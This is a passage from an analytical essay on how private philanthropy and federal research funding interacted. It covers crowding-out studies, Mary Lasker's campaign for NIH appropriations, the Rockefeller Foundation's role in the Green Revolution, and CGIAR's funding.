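Philanthropy's total spending on research in the 1940s is less certain, because no data series tracks it under a single definition. Foundations' share of research money fell most in that decade, and they may also have cut their real spending, as the Rockefeller Foundation did slightly in the natural sciences. From 1953, however, their share fell because federal budgets grew, and nonprofit funders as a group were giving more.

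Murray found that the leading universities' own funds rose from 12 percent of their research spending in 1972 to 19 percent in 1991, then stayed near that level. Conn and colleagues attribute the growth in universities' own research spending since the 1980s largely to rising endowments, but this is hard to reconcile with their estimate that endowments provide only about a quarter of the money.

### Evidence on crowding out

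Philanthropy's share would have fallen even if no donor had reacted to the government, so the fall does not show that federal grants drove private donors away, as Bush's advisers had feared they would. Testing for crowding out requires estimating what donors would have given if federal spending had been different.

Lanahan and colleagues used federal survey data to follow 3,460 academic fields at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. A field here means something like the chemistry department at one university. They included only fields that received federal money in all five years, which accounted for about 91 percent of federal research funding in the survey. They modeled changes within each field so that lasting differences between, say, a rich medical school and a small physics department would not distort the result. They also controlled for other funders' spending. To reduce the risk of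 confusing cause and effect, they used funding in earlier years to predict current funding.

In one study, a 1 percent increase in federal research funding was associated with increases of 0.411 percent in nonprofit funding, 0.468 percent in industry funding and 0.217 percent in state and local funding. This suggests that federal funding attracts money from other sources, an effect called crowding in. The increase in nonprofit funding was larger in the life sciences (0.646 percent) and in the social sciences and psychology (0.627 percent).

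These percentages represent small sums of nonprofit money because nonprofit funders started from a much smaller base. In an average life-science field at a public university, a 1 percent increase in federal money was about $224,000 and was associated with a $12,800 increase in nonprofit money, or less than 6 cents per federal dollar. At private universities, it was about 8 cents.

The evidence for cause and effect is also weak. The results failed the Sargan test, a standard statistical check of whether the earlier funding levels were valid predictors. Lanahan and colleagues replied that the test is unreliable in models with as many predictors as theirs, and they did not claim to have shown causation. A department that hires an outstanding scientist may attract more money from all funders without one influencing another. The model also treated the 30 percent of nonprofit observations that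 were zero as one dollar, so a department's first foundation grant counted as a huge percentage increase.

Lanahan and colleagues also left out institutional funds, so they could not tell whether universities moved endowment money elsewhere when federal grants arrived. Five years of data are also too few to show whether foundations gradually leave a field because the government has entered it.

Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood found in 2015 that an extra federal dollar for academic life sciences brought in about 26 cents from other funders. Federal and nonfederal funding grew together while Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Afterward the pattern partly reversed, and at research-intensive universities nonfederal money tended to replace federal money.

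A later study has a stronger design, but it concerns companies. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) uses grant records from 22 universities for 2001 to 2017. It compares researchers whose narrow fields had temporary federal cuts of at least 40 percent with researchers whose fields did not. The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14 percent, less than their federal funding did. In fields that received any company money, that money rose by 29 percent. Companies thus replaced part of the loss, as one would expect if federal grants had been displacing some of their spending. The affected researchers also published about 15 percent less and patented more, so the kind of work they produced changed along with their funding. Foundations might react differently, since they have no products to develop.

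Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023) studied individual donors by examining every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. National Science Foundation grants increased the number of donations but reduced their average size, while other federal research money had no detectable effect on either.

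## Mary Lasker and the campaign for federal medical research money

Mary Lasker used private money to increase federal funding for medical research. She was a New York businesswoman when she married Albert Lasker in 1940, and he had grown rich advertising brands such as Lucky Strike cigarettes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Biographical Overview*, Albert insisted that the medical progress she wanted would take government money. She answered that she knew nobody in government, but he did.

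### Remaking the cancer society

In September 1943, Lasker and her friend Florence Mahoney, whose husband was an heir to the Cox newspaper chain, visited the director of the American Society for the Control of Cancer. The society collected about $372,000 that year and had never raised any money for research, according to *Angel in Mink* (Haley, 2022), a biography from a group that lobbies for more medical research money. Physicians dominated the society's board.

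The Laskers recruited people from advertising and business. Emerson Foote, a protégé of Albert's, joined the board, and he and an editor at *Reader's Digest* published three short appeals that raised about $125,000. Mary offered to pay for professional fundraisers if the society kept a quarter of the 1945 proceeds for research. She also persuaded the board to take half its members from outside medicine. By the fall, the director and several of his allies had resigned. The renamed American Cancer Society raised nearly $4.3 million in 1945 and set aside $960,000 of it for research.

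In 1946 the American Cancer Society put $2.5 million into cancer research, while the federal National Cancer Institute had an appropriation of $549,000. Lasker found the gap disturbing and began to press for federal money as well. For fiscal year 1948 Congress gave the institute $14.5 million, slightly more than the $14 million that the society raised in all of 1948, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. Lasker said that a day with the government could raise more money than ten years of going door to door, according to an obituary republished by the Cancer History Project.

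### How the lobby worked

Lasker's first ally in Congress was Claude Pepper, a Democratic senator from Florida who was running for reelection in 1944. Over dinner, she and Mahoney told him that the government's wartime medical research should continue in peacetime. They also promised him support from the Mahoneys' newspaper and campaign money from the Laskers. That autumn he held hearings on the nation's health, for which Lasker supplied disease statistics and suggested witnesses.

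In 1946 Congress passed a law to create a National Institute of Mental Health and authorized $17 million for training and research. Lasker and Mahoney mistakenly thought this guaranteed the money. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the funds in a separate appropriation. A year later it appropriated $458,000. From then on, the two women paid close attention to the subcommittees that wrote the health budget.

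Publicity helped build support for federal funding. The Laskers set up a foundation in 1942, and from 1946 it gave awards of $15,000 to medical researchers, according to City Journal's *The Prize That Remade Medical Research*. The prizes drew attention to successful research, and several winners later became the lobby's best witnesses. Mahoney obtained favorable editorials in the Cox papers.

Campaign gifts gave Lasker access to politicians. Her own were usually $500 to $1,000, and she also introduced useful candidates to other donors. Small sums could matter a great deal in small states. In Columbia University Libraries' *Mary Lasker* (2006), a transcript of her oral history interviews, she recalled that she and a fellow donor gave Edmund Muskie of Maine $8,000, probably more than half of his campaign fund. She called money "just an introduction". When the chairman of the House appropriations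 subcommittee asked her to help with a costly party, she agreed because she would "do anything for anybody on any Appropriations Sub-Committee" that dealt with health.

Officials of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to defend the president's budget in public, but Lasker could consult the heads of the institutes about a larger figure and request it herself. One request, for $124.9 million, included separate amounts for cancer, heart disease, mental health, arthritis and neurological diseases. From 1950 she organized witnesses from health charities to testify for such sums every year.

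The National Library of Medicine's *Mary Lasker and the Growth of the National Institutes of Health* describes the congressional hearings on the NIH budget. John Fogarty, a Democrat from Rhode Island who chaired the House subcommittee on health appropriations, began by scolding the administration's officials for cutting the NIH request. He then called the witnesses Lasker had recruited, including the heart surgeon Michael DeBakey and the cancer researcher Sidney Farber. Mike Gorman, a journalist who ran her Washington office, coached less famous doctors to speak plainly and ask for large increases. Afterward, Gorman and James Shannon, the director of NIH from 1955 to 1968, helped Fogarty write a report recommending more money. Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, who chaired the corresponding Senate subcommittee, then did the same and raised the amount again.

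The head of a federal agency was therefore helping to write the report that gave his agency more money than the president had requested. The amount Congress added to the president's request reached $155 million for fiscal 1962. Lasker remembered the 1959 budget round as a hard fight with hostile House members, but it ended with $400 million for NIH, $106 million more than the year before.

### The institutes' budgets

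In fiscal 1945, NIH had a budget of about $2.8 million, and cancer was the only disease with its own institute. The table uses NIH's record of appropriations, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Cancer institute | Heart institute | All institutes except mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
| 1950 | 18.9 | 10.7 | 31.4 |
| 1955 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 62.4 |
| 1960 | 91.3 | 62.2 | 285.9 |
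| 1965 | 150.0 | 124.8 | 608.3 |
| 1970 | 181.5 | 160.6 | 961.9 |
| 1972 | 378.8 | 232.6 | 1,387.5 |
| 1974 | 527.5 | 289.6 | 1,610.4 |

The last column omits mental health because that institute left NIH in 1967. It also omits the agency's general funds. Some of that money went to a new institute in 1966, so the column overstates growth in the late 1960s.

### The National Cancer Act of 1971

Lasker's husband had died of cancer in 1952, and by the late 1960s she wanted an all-out campaign against the disease. In December 1969 a committee she had founded ran full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "MR. NIXON: YOU CAN CURE CANCER". They quoted Farber as saying that a cure was close and needed only will, money and planning on the scale of the moon landing. Lasker wanted a separate cancer agency that would report directly to the president, as NASA did.

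Electoral politics helped Lasker's campaign. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lasker, Mary Woodward*, Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible rival to President Nixon in 1972, took over a key health subcommittee in January 1971. Nixon did not want to leave the issue to Kennedy and called for an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer. When the cancer bill stalled in the Senate, Lasker turned to her friend Ann Landers, an advice columnist, whose readers flooded senators with mail.

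NIH officials and university scientists opposed a separate agency, and Congress compromised. The cancer institute stayed within NIH, but the president would appoint its director and it would send its budget requests straight to the White House. The act authorized $1.59 billion over three years. Congress appropriated $378.8 million, $492.2 million and $527.5 million for fiscal 1972 to 1974, a total of about $1.40 billion, or 12 percent less than authorized. Even so, the institute's budget more than doubled from its 1971 level of $233 million.

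### How much leverage did she have?

Leverage is the amount of other people's money that a donor's spending brings into a cause. For an advocate, it is the public money that the government would not have spent without the campaign, divided by the campaign's cost. Both figures are uncertain for Lasker.

City Journal puts the Laskers' fortune at $45 million, which is a very high upper limit on what Mary Lasker could have spent on lobbying. If she had spent all of it, and if she was responsible for the whole $155 million addition for 1962, that addition alone would have returned about $3.40 for every dollar she spent. Prices nearly doubled between 1942 and 1961, and adjusting the fortune for this lowers the return to about $1.90.

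Her actual costs were much lower. She said that she supported at least 50 congressional candidates in 1972. At $500 to $1,000 each, this would have cost $25,000 to $50,000. Suppose that larger gifts, staff, advertising and prizes brought the total to $500,000 a year, probably a generous allowance. The results for fiscal 1962 then depend on how much of the addition she caused:

| Share of the $155 million due to her | Extra federal money | Return per dollar |
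|---|---|---|
| 100% | $155 million | $310 |
| 10% | $15.5 million | $31 |
| 1% | $1.55 million | $3.10 |

Lasker would have brought in more than she spent if she had been responsible for even a third of one percent of the added funding. But 1962 was an exceptionally good year, and the calculation doesn't measure medical results.

### Why the growth was not hers alone

Public support for medical research also had other causes. The draft had shown how unhealthy many Americans were, because the military rejected about a third of prospective recruits on medical grounds. Wartime research had produced successes such as penicillin and the atomic bomb, and the country was growing richer.

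Federal officials also took an important early step without Lasker. Stephen Strickland's *Politics, Science, and Dread Disease* (1972), the main history of the subject, describes an after-hours meeting in January 1946, when the wartime medical committee was about to close. The committee's head went through its research contracts one by one, asking who wanted each, and the Army and Navy representatives deferred every time to the director of NIH. NIH's money for research grants rose from $180,000 in 1945 to $4 million in 1947, mostly because of these contracts. Haley, who retells the story, thinks Lasker may never have known about the meeting. She argues that Lasker still deserves some credit because of the Pepper hearings and her memo to the White House, but this is a guess about Lasker's influence.

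Federal science budgets also grew in fields that had no disease lobby. Between fiscal 1952 and 1959, the National Science Foundation's budget rose by about $129 million, partly because of Sputnik, while the National Cancer Institute's rose by about $56 million.

Lasker's results also depended heavily on who held office. From 1950 to 1955 she brought witnesses to Congress every year, but the cancer institute's appropriation grew by only $2.8 million. The appropriation quadrupled in the next five years, after the Democrats had regained Congress and Shannon had taken over NIH. Fogarty died in 1967, and Hill and Shannon retired in 1968. In 1969 Congress cut the NIH budget by $20 million, then the largest cut in the agency's history, although Lasker was as active as ever. This suggests that her campaign greatly helped officials who already supported her goals, but could not make up for their absence.

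### Critics and replies

Many NIH scientists welcomed the money but disliked how Congress divided it. They wanted it allocated by scientific discipline and expert review, and some called bills creating institutes for particular diseases "disease-of-the-month-club" legislation. Others thought the lobby favored cancer and heart disease, which mostly kill older people, over accidents, prevention and efforts to stop people smoking. In 1967 the journalist Elizabeth Drew found Lasker "too covetous of power" in "The Health Syndicate", an article about the lobby in *The Atlantic Monthly*, which Lasker called vicious.

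Lasker usually defended her influence by saying that, as a taxpayer, she had a right to help decide how the government spent her money. But every taxpayer had that right, and very few could get an appointment with a subcommittee chairman. A better defense is that voters cared about diseases rather than scientific disciplines, so a research budget divided by discipline would probably have been much smaller. Scientists outside the National Institutes of Health also benefited, because the institutes' main function was to award them grants.

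Another complaint was that research had taken the place of medical care. The Laskers had supported President Truman's plan for national health insurance, which most doctors and business leaders opposed. Mary then concentrated on research, more from political necessity than from choice. Research money had no organized opponents for years. Robin Wolfe Scheffler, a historian of cancer research, says in The Cancer Letter's *ACT for NIH publishes Mary Lasker biography to use in lobbying* that Lasker's career raises the question of whether disease is a biological or a political problem.

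Lasker and Shannon disagreed most about basic research. The National Library of Medicine's *From Bench to Bedside* reports that she wanted scientists to start developing drugs once they were 60 percent sure of success. Shannon thought that expensive projects such as an artificial heart were premature and would take money from better work. The record is mixed:

- At her urging, Hill added $5 million to the 1968 budget to test clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. NIH scientists had not asked for the money and warned that a conclusive trial would take ten years and more than $50 million. They were right about the trial, and by 1980 researchers had found that the drug had serious side effects and helped few patients.
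- Congress put $3 million into cancer chemotherapy in 1954 after Farber testified, and within three years almost half of the cancer institute's budget went to testing chemical compounds. The program's first director predicted a complete cure. By the 1980s scientists had about thirty useful drugs, which helped children especially.
- In 1972, at her suggestion, the government began a program to teach doctors and the public about high blood pressure. A large trial had already shown that treatment reduced the risk of heart disease and stroke.

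The push for quick results worked best for blood pressure, where evidence already existed. It worked less well for clofibrate, which Lasker was enthusiastic about despite the lack of evidence.

The same problem affected the campaign against cancer on a larger scale. Sol Spiegelman, who directed a cancer research institute at Columbia University, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. No general cure followed, and Lasker lost influence as the public grew more skeptical. She later said of the shortage of new treatments, "I did something wrong." The National Cancer Institute's budget still grew, by NIH's figures, to $1.0 billion in 1980, roughly double its 1971 level after inflation, although the National Library of Medicine describes the act's funding as barely keeping up with inflation in the 1970s.

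### Acting as a citizen

Much of this was legal only because Lasker did not do it through her foundation. Tax law allowed charities, including foundations, to lobby only as an insubstantial part of their work, and from 1954 it barred them from supporting candidates. In the Columbia University Libraries transcript, her interviewer assumed that her campaign gifts went through her Washington committee. She corrected him, saying that she gave "as a citizen", directly to candidates or their own committees, from money on which she had taken no tax deduction.

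Lasker also paid for lobbying organizations. According to the National Library of Medicine, Gorman ran one of them for about forty years. It was first called the National Mental Health Committee and later the National Committee Against Mental Illness. The Lasker Foundation could safely give prizes, while she and these groups asked Congress for money. The law on private foundations became stricter still in 1969, so a foundation that wanted to copy her whole method would have needed a donor willing to pay for the political work separately, without a tax deduction.

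## Rockefeller's turn to agriculture and the Green Revolution

While Mary Lasker pressed Congress for medical research money, the Rockefeller Foundation was building an agricultural program in poorer countries. Its plant breeders started in Mexico, and in the late 1960s their new varieties spread across much of Asia and Latin America. The steep rise in harvests that followed became known as the Green Revolution. In the same period, the foundation reduced its support for molecular biology in the United States, which federal agencies had begun to fund. The timing only partly supports the idea that federal money caused the foundation to move from laboratory research to agriculture.

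### The Mexican program

In 1941 the Rockefeller Foundation sent a team of specialists to study farming in Mexico, according to Warren Weaver's retrospective in the foundation's 1958 report. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, dates this survey to 1943 and puts its cost at $20,000. Weaver wrote that the work cost $10,000, $30,000 and $20,000 in its first three years and nearly $200,000 in the fourth, so the Roundtable's figure is probably the whole budget for 1943.

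After the survey, the Mexican government invited the foundation to help. J. George Harrar, a plant pathologist, joined the staff in 1942 to direct the work. In October 1943 the two sides agreed to set up an Office of Special Studies inside Mexico's Ministry of Agriculture. Mexico provided land, labor and young graduates, and the foundation provided senior scientists.

The Rockefeller Foundation ran this program itself, starting with one of its own scientists and one Mexican associate. Norman Borlaug, a plant pathologist who had worked for the chemical company DuPont, joined in 1944 and later led the wheat breeding. By 1958 the program employed 18 foundation staff and about 104 Mexicans, who worked on livestock and on crops including corn, wheat, beans and potatoes. Students could work during vacations at the program's main station, next to the national agricultural college at Chapingo. Over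 450 Mexicans trained in the program in its first fifteen years, and most stayed in agricultural development.

Visitors from other countries also trained there and went home with favorable reports. Requests for similar programs followed, and the foundation started work in Colombia in 1950, in six Central American countries in 1954, in Chile in 1955 and in India in 1956. By then Harrar had drawn up rules for the programs. The host country had to invite the foundation, and the program became part of the country's agriculture ministry. Local scientists were to begin as junior associates and eventually lead the research. The foundation set no closing date, but would stay until the work could succeed without it.

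Mexico imported more than 300,000 tons of wheat a year in the mid-1940s. In 1955 officials announced that imports would soon be unnecessary. Harrar attributed the change partly to the new varieties and partly to more fertilizer and irrigation.

### Rust resistance and short straw

According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, disease was destroying half of Mexico's wheat harvest in the early 1940s. Borlaug and his colleagues crossed wheat varieties, selected the offspring that stayed healthy, and in 1948 released their first variety resistant to rust, a fungal disease. By the mid-1950s, farmers had planted resistant varieties on an estimated 95 percent of the country's wheat land. Resistance also let them grow wheat on a large scale in the rainy season, when rust had made it too risky.

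Disease resistance protects a harvest but does little to raise a healthy plant's maximum yield. Fertilizer can raise it, but traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and tend to topple over before the harvest when heavily fertilized. From the mid-1950s, the breeders in Mexico therefore worked on semi-dwarf wheat, which has short, stiff straw that can hold up a heavy head of grain and puts more of its energy into grain. Farmers could now apply much more fertilizer and get a larger crop.

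*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) traces how quickly these varieties spread. Borlaug took semi-dwarf seed to India in 1963, and India and Pakistan released varieties from the Mexican program around 1965. By 1970, farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan were growing high-yielding wheat on nearly 10 million hectares. By 1977–78, that area had doubled to about two thirds of the four countries' wheat land.

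Rice followed a similar course. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. India's national program was then making at most a few dozen rice crosses a year, while the institute averaged over 2,500 in its early years. One of its first crosses led to IR8, a semi-dwarf variety that farmers planted over a huge area. The institute gave its varieties away, and farmers could save the seed and share it with their neighbors or sell it to them, so adoption did not depend on a company's prices or even on a capable government.

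### The handover of 1971

In 1966 the foundation and the Mexican government turned the international part of the Mexican work into a separate research center for maize and wheat, known by its Spanish acronym CIMMYT. Two more centers, in Nigeria and Colombia, followed in 1967 to work on other crops and growing conditions. Four centers were becoming too expensive for two foundations, so Harrar, by then president of the Rockefeller Foundation, and his counterparts at Ford asked governments and aid agencies to share the cost. In 1971 these donors formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR. Rockefeller and Ford remained members, but governments and the World Bank came to supply most of the money. CGIAR now has 15 centers and a research budget of just over $900 million a year.

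Under Harrar's rules, each host country was to take over its own program, and in Mexico this largely happened. The rules did not cover research that served many countries. No single government had much reason to pay for such research, so it needed a group of donors.

### Did federal science money cause the turn?

The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican program is a poor example of federal grants displacing a foundation. When the foundation surveyed Mexican agriculture in 1941, large federal spending on university science had barely begun, and nobody knew whether it would outlast the war. The program was also too small to have replaced the foundation's spending on science. Its first three years cost $60,000 in total, while Weaver's division had roughly $2 million a year when he took it over. The biology program also ran alongside the Mexican program for another decade.

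Government funding explains the Rockefeller Foundation's changes in the early 1950s much better. Weaver wrote in 1958 that federal agencies and the disease charities had made large sums available for American biology since the war. The foundation therefore reduced its grants for biological research in the United States from about 1951. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits Weaver with planning this withdrawal. He urged the trustees to turn to agriculture, where plant breeders could use what molecular biologists had learned.

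Weaver softened the withdrawal in two ways. About half a dozen research groups, departments and universities with long ties to the foundation received large "definitive final grants". A larger number of outstanding scientists received flexible grants for five or seven years. They could spend the money on any part of their work, draw up to about 50 percent more than the yearly average in a given year, and keep whatever they did not spend. According to an internal memorandum from 1953, federal and other project grants were short and tied to specified work, so a scientist who wanted to hire a promising young researcher might have to wait months for a decision. A scientist with flexible money in reserve could make the offer at once, and often never needed to spend the reserve.

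By 1958 the foundation was appropriating slightly more for agriculture ($6.27 million) than for biological and medical research ($6.20 million). Of the 32 main grants for biological and medical research listed in its annual report, 27 went to institutions outside the United States, including universities in Turku, Brussels and São Paulo. But two of the five American grants, $1.5 million for Dartmouth College and $560,000 for Brown University, made up a third of the money, and both helped to pay for buildings. The foundation had cut back on American research projects, where federal money was plentiful, but was still willing to help American institutions expand.

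The budget headings also make the move from biology to agriculture look bigger than it was. Weaver noted that many of the agricultural grants to universities could just as well have counted as experimental biology. In 1957, 41 percent of the agricultural appropriations went to research grants and 38 percent to the field programs. The agricultural grants of 1958 included money for research on corn at Harvard, corn genetics at Nebraska and genetic variation at Purdue.

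Weaver also believed that biology still lagged behind and needed more than the government had provided. Federal agencies spent nearly two thirds of their research money on the physical sciences in fiscal 1957. Even so, they spent $278 million on the life sciences, about 45 times what the foundation gave biological and medical research the following year. Federal money thus explains much of the foundation's retreat from American biology and probably helped its agricultural work grow in the 1950s, but it does not explain why the foundation went to Mexico.

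### Health work, war and the Cold War

The foundation's health campaigns better explain its agricultural program in Mexico. After decades of health work abroad, it knew how to run field stations with foreign ministries. Dean Rusk, its president, wrote in 1958 that it had withdrawn from large health operations as governments and international organizations took them over. Public funders may therefore have encouraged the agricultural program to grow by taking over health work as well as laboratory science.

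The war had closed off much of Europe by the time of the survey. In 1939 the foundation had 110 projects in 22 European countries, with about $4 million at stake. According to another history from the Rockefeller Archive Center, Raymond Fosdick, the foundation's president, saw opportunities in Europe disappearing and expected to do more in the United States and Latin America. Vice President Henry Wallace, who had founded a seed-corn company, also prompted the change. He returned from a trip to Mexico convinced that higher yields of corn and beans would help the country more than anything else, and told Fosdick so in early 1941.

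The 1941 decision predated the Cold War, but the later expansion into Asia was partly a response to it. Rusk, who became secretary of state in 1961, warned in the 1958 report that if development disappointed people in newly independent countries, their frustration could lead to political extremism. John Perkins, in *Geopolitics and the Green Revolution* (1997), argues that American planners believed population growth led to hunger, then unrest, then communism, and so saw wheat breeding as a matter of national security. Nick Cullather's *The Hungry World* (2010) is more critical of this thinking and argues that American officials reduced the many problems of rural Asia to a race between food and population, which they could then claim to be winning with new seeds.

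These criticisms concern motives and the way officials described their success. They do not settle how much the varieties raised harvests and incomes, but the politics helps economists estimate this. If donors chose where and when to act out of fear of famine and revolution, they were not simply picking countries that were about to prosper anyway. Gollin and his co-authors rely partly on this argument in their study.

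### What the new varieties achieved

The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin led an earlier evaluation, which covered eleven crops from 1960 to 2000. They broke down the growth in output to see how much came from farming more land and how much from higher yields, and then estimated how much of the growth in yields came from new varieties. The table gives their results for two regions in the 1980s and 1990s, as reported by IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science:

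| Region | Output growth from land | Output growth from yields | Yield growth from new varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | −32% | 132% | 36% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 88% | 11% | 130% |

The first two columns must show the shares of output growth that came from changes in land and yields, because the two figures for each region add up to about 100 percent. The assessment describes them as the changes themselves. Latin American farmers produced more on less land. African farmers increased output mostly by clearing more land, and their yields would have fallen slightly without the new varieties.

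This method divides the credit between semi-dwarf wheat and fertilizer, but any such division is partly arbitrary because semi-dwarf wheat needs fertilizer to reach its potential and fertilizer does much less for tall wheat. The method also provides little evidence of how the rest of the economy would have developed without the new varieties.

*Two Blades of Grass* deals with both problems, in two steps. The first relies on differences in when breeders released high-yielding varieties of each crop: wheat and rice around 1965, sorghum and millet only in the 1980s. In 90 developing countries, Gollin and his co-authors compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with those of crops that did not yet have them, within the same country and year. A drought or a general increase in the use of tractors affects both groups, so it has little effect on the comparison. This also answers a common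 objection to the story of India's success, that harvests would have recovered from the droughts of the mid-1960s anyway. New varieties raised yield growth by as much as 1.3 percentage points a year, and yields of the different crops had followed similar trends beforehand.

In the second step, the economists combined these gains into one figure for each country, weighting each crop by its share of production before the Green Revolution:

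G = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Here, s is a crop's initial share and a is its yield with the new varieties, relative to its yield without them. Suppose a country got half its harvest from a crop whose yields rose by 60 percent and half from one whose yields rose by 10 percent. Its figure would be 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.35, an increase of 35 percent. For the developing countries together, the increase from 1965 to 2010 was 44 percent. The economists then tested whether countries with larger increases also had faster economic growth.

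The Green Revolution is estimated to have raised incomes substantially. If it had come ten years later, income per person in 2010 would have been an estimated 17 percent lower, or $1,273 after adjusting for differences in prices. In today's least developed countries the loss would have been $392. The developing world would also have had 223 million more people, because higher yields reduced birth rates. The total loss of output by 2010 would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Income rises by more than the value of the extra food because farming needs fewer workers, and those who leave it usually move to more productive jobs. About a fifth of the effect comes from lower birth rates, which increased the share of people of working age.

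The first step is more convincing than the second. Countries that depend on rice and wheat are concentrated in Asia, where incomes also rose quickly for other reasons, such as manufacturing for export. If the model does not fully account for these, it overstates the seeds' effect. The economists put little weight on their most dramatic figure, that incomes might be half as high if the Green Revolution had never happened. While writing early drafts, Gollin served on a panel that assesses CGIAR's impact. An earlier version of the study, in which Gollin and colleagues measured how much farmers had adopted the new varieties, also found large gains in income and declines in mortality and fertility.

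Even if the effect were much smaller, it would be worth far more than the foundation spent. By the end of 1958 the foundation had appropriated about $29 million for agriculture, or perhaps $230 million in 2010 prices. A loss of $83 trillion from ten years' delay is about $23 billion a day, if spread evenly. Taken at face value, these figures imply that bringing the Green Revolution forward by a quarter of an hour would have produced benefits equal to the foundation's spending. Its later spending was larger, and governments and farmers paid for much of the work, but allowing for this would add hours or days rather than years. Nobody can measure how long it would have taken for someone else to start the work.

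The Green Revolution also appears to have improved health. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) combined records of more than 600,000 births in 37 developing countries with maps of where modern crop varieties spread between 1961 and 2000. They estimated that the varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a starting level of 18 percent, with larger effects in poor households. Infant mortality is a more direct measure of human benefit than national income, but places that adopted the new seeds early may also have gained roads and clinics sooner, which could explain part of the reduction.

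### Who lost, and what it cost the land

Cheaper food helped anyone who had to buy it. But Evenson and Gollin found in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did. A farmer whose land did not suit the new varieties had the same harvest as before and earned less for it. Many such farmers lived in sub-Saharan Africa. According to IAASTD, some modern varieties were less well adapted than traditional ones or lacked qualities people wanted in their food.

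Africa also gained late because of where earlier research had taken place. Scientists in North America, Europe and Japan had studied wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the international breeders could start from excellent plants. They had much less to work with for cassava, sorghum and millet. The foundation had made a similar choice in biology in the 1930s, when it preferred sciences that were ready to advance to those that needed years of preparation. Gains eventually spread more widely. In *The Green Revolution*, Gollin, Parente and Evenson found effects in essentially all crops and regions, though the size of the effects varied greatly.

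The new varieties did best with irrigation and plenty of fertilizer, both of which have damaged the environment. In parts of northwestern India, farmers have pumped groundwater faster than rain can replace it. The Yaqui Valley in Sonora, where Borlaug tested much of his wheat, is now a significant source of nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas that heavily fertilized soil gives off. Evenson and Gollin, quoted in Mantell (2003), replied that it is unclear what alternative could have fed a growing population with less environmental harm. The 2021 study supports them on land use, since it found that higher yields tended to reduce the area under cultivation. But leaving forests uncleared does not restore groundwater, and governments that subsidized water and fertilizer could have cut those subsidies and still kept the new varieties.

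The breeders also recognized early on that successful new varieties would replace the older ones they were bred from. By 1947 the Mexican program had collected some 1,500 kinds of corn. A committee of American scientists then obtained $85,000 from a federal aid agency to collect more across Latin America, and it had over 11,000 samples by 1955. The foundation's president had insisted that the foundation should not have to maintain the samples indefinitely, but no other donor came forward, and it ended up doing so. When CIMMYT inherited the corn collection, the refrigeration was broken and staff could spend a week looking for a particular seed.

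### Back to the laboratory

By the early 1980s CGIAR and other agencies were doing much of the agricultural work that the foundation had started. In 1981 outside reviewers advised the foundation to support research again, and in 1984 the trustees approved a program in rice biotechnology that they expected to last 10 to 15 years. Rice fed a large part of the world, but molecular biologists had neglected it. They had no map of its DNA and no evidence that they could add new genes to the plant.

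As the Rockefeller Archive Center describes it, the program resembled Weaver's work in the 1930s. Officers made grants to strong laboratories, including Cornell, Stanford and Ghent, and persuaded some reluctant ones to take up rice. Scientists had a map of rice DNA by 1988 and had added a gene to the plant by 1990. The foundation then paid to train researchers in the countries that ate the most rice. By the time the program ended in 2000, about 700 scientists from some 30 countries had taken part, and rice had become the main model for research on cereal genes.

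Golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, was still a laboratory plant in 2000, and no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. The Archive Center's claim that it offered better nutrition to millions is premature.

The rice program is a better example than the Mexican program of a foundation making way for public money. Governments had taken over most of the cost of the international centers, and the foundation moved to a science that few others would fund for poor countries. But it could move on only because those governments kept funding the centers.

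They have recently become less dependable. SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships* reports projections that American aid of all kinds would fall from $64 billion in 2023 to $28 billion in 2026. Britain, France and Germany were also cutting aid, and donors increasingly tied their money to short projects. The Pulitzer Center reports that public support for agricultural science was already weakening when the American cuts came, because rich countries had grown complacent about their food supply and left research to companies.

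CGIAR has so far coped better than these figures might suggest. At a meeting in December 2025, Switzerland promised $15.5 million for that year and Norway promised 264 million kroner for 2026 to 2028, but CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025) called funding a "structural constraint". Ismahane Elouafi, CGIAR's managing director, told the donors in June that CGIAR had delivered 91 percent of its planned work in 2025 despite a budget shortfall, and that funding had increased in 2026 (Elouafi, *EMD Update*, 2026). This is the organization's own assessment. For the same meeting, CGIAR staff prepared a plan to find new sources of money, including new partnerships with philanthropists.

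## The doctrine of foundations as risk capital, and how it has been tested

In a 1963 speech, Everett Case, president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, compared foundations to venture capitalists, who invest in new businesses and expect some of them to fail. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's work in Mexico as an example of what foundations could achieve (in F. Emerson Andrews, *Foundations: 20 Viewpoints*, 1965). The comparison grew into the doctrine of foundations as risk capital, which holds that they should back uncertain ideas that governments and markets will not yet fund. The doctrine gave foundations a reason to exist after governments had begun to outspend them, but there has never been much evidence that most foundations followed it.

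### From Embree to the Peterson Commission

The idea that foundations should pay for experiments and offer the successful ones for public adoption is older than the comparison with venture capital. The Rockefeller Foundation's officers were coming to believe it when Edwin Embree joined in 1917. According to *Rosenwald's Shadow*, Philanthropy Roundtable's review of a biography of Embree, he came to dislike the foundation's "bureaucratic tendencies". He left in 1928 to run the Julius Rosenwald Fund, which had built schools for black children in the rural South.

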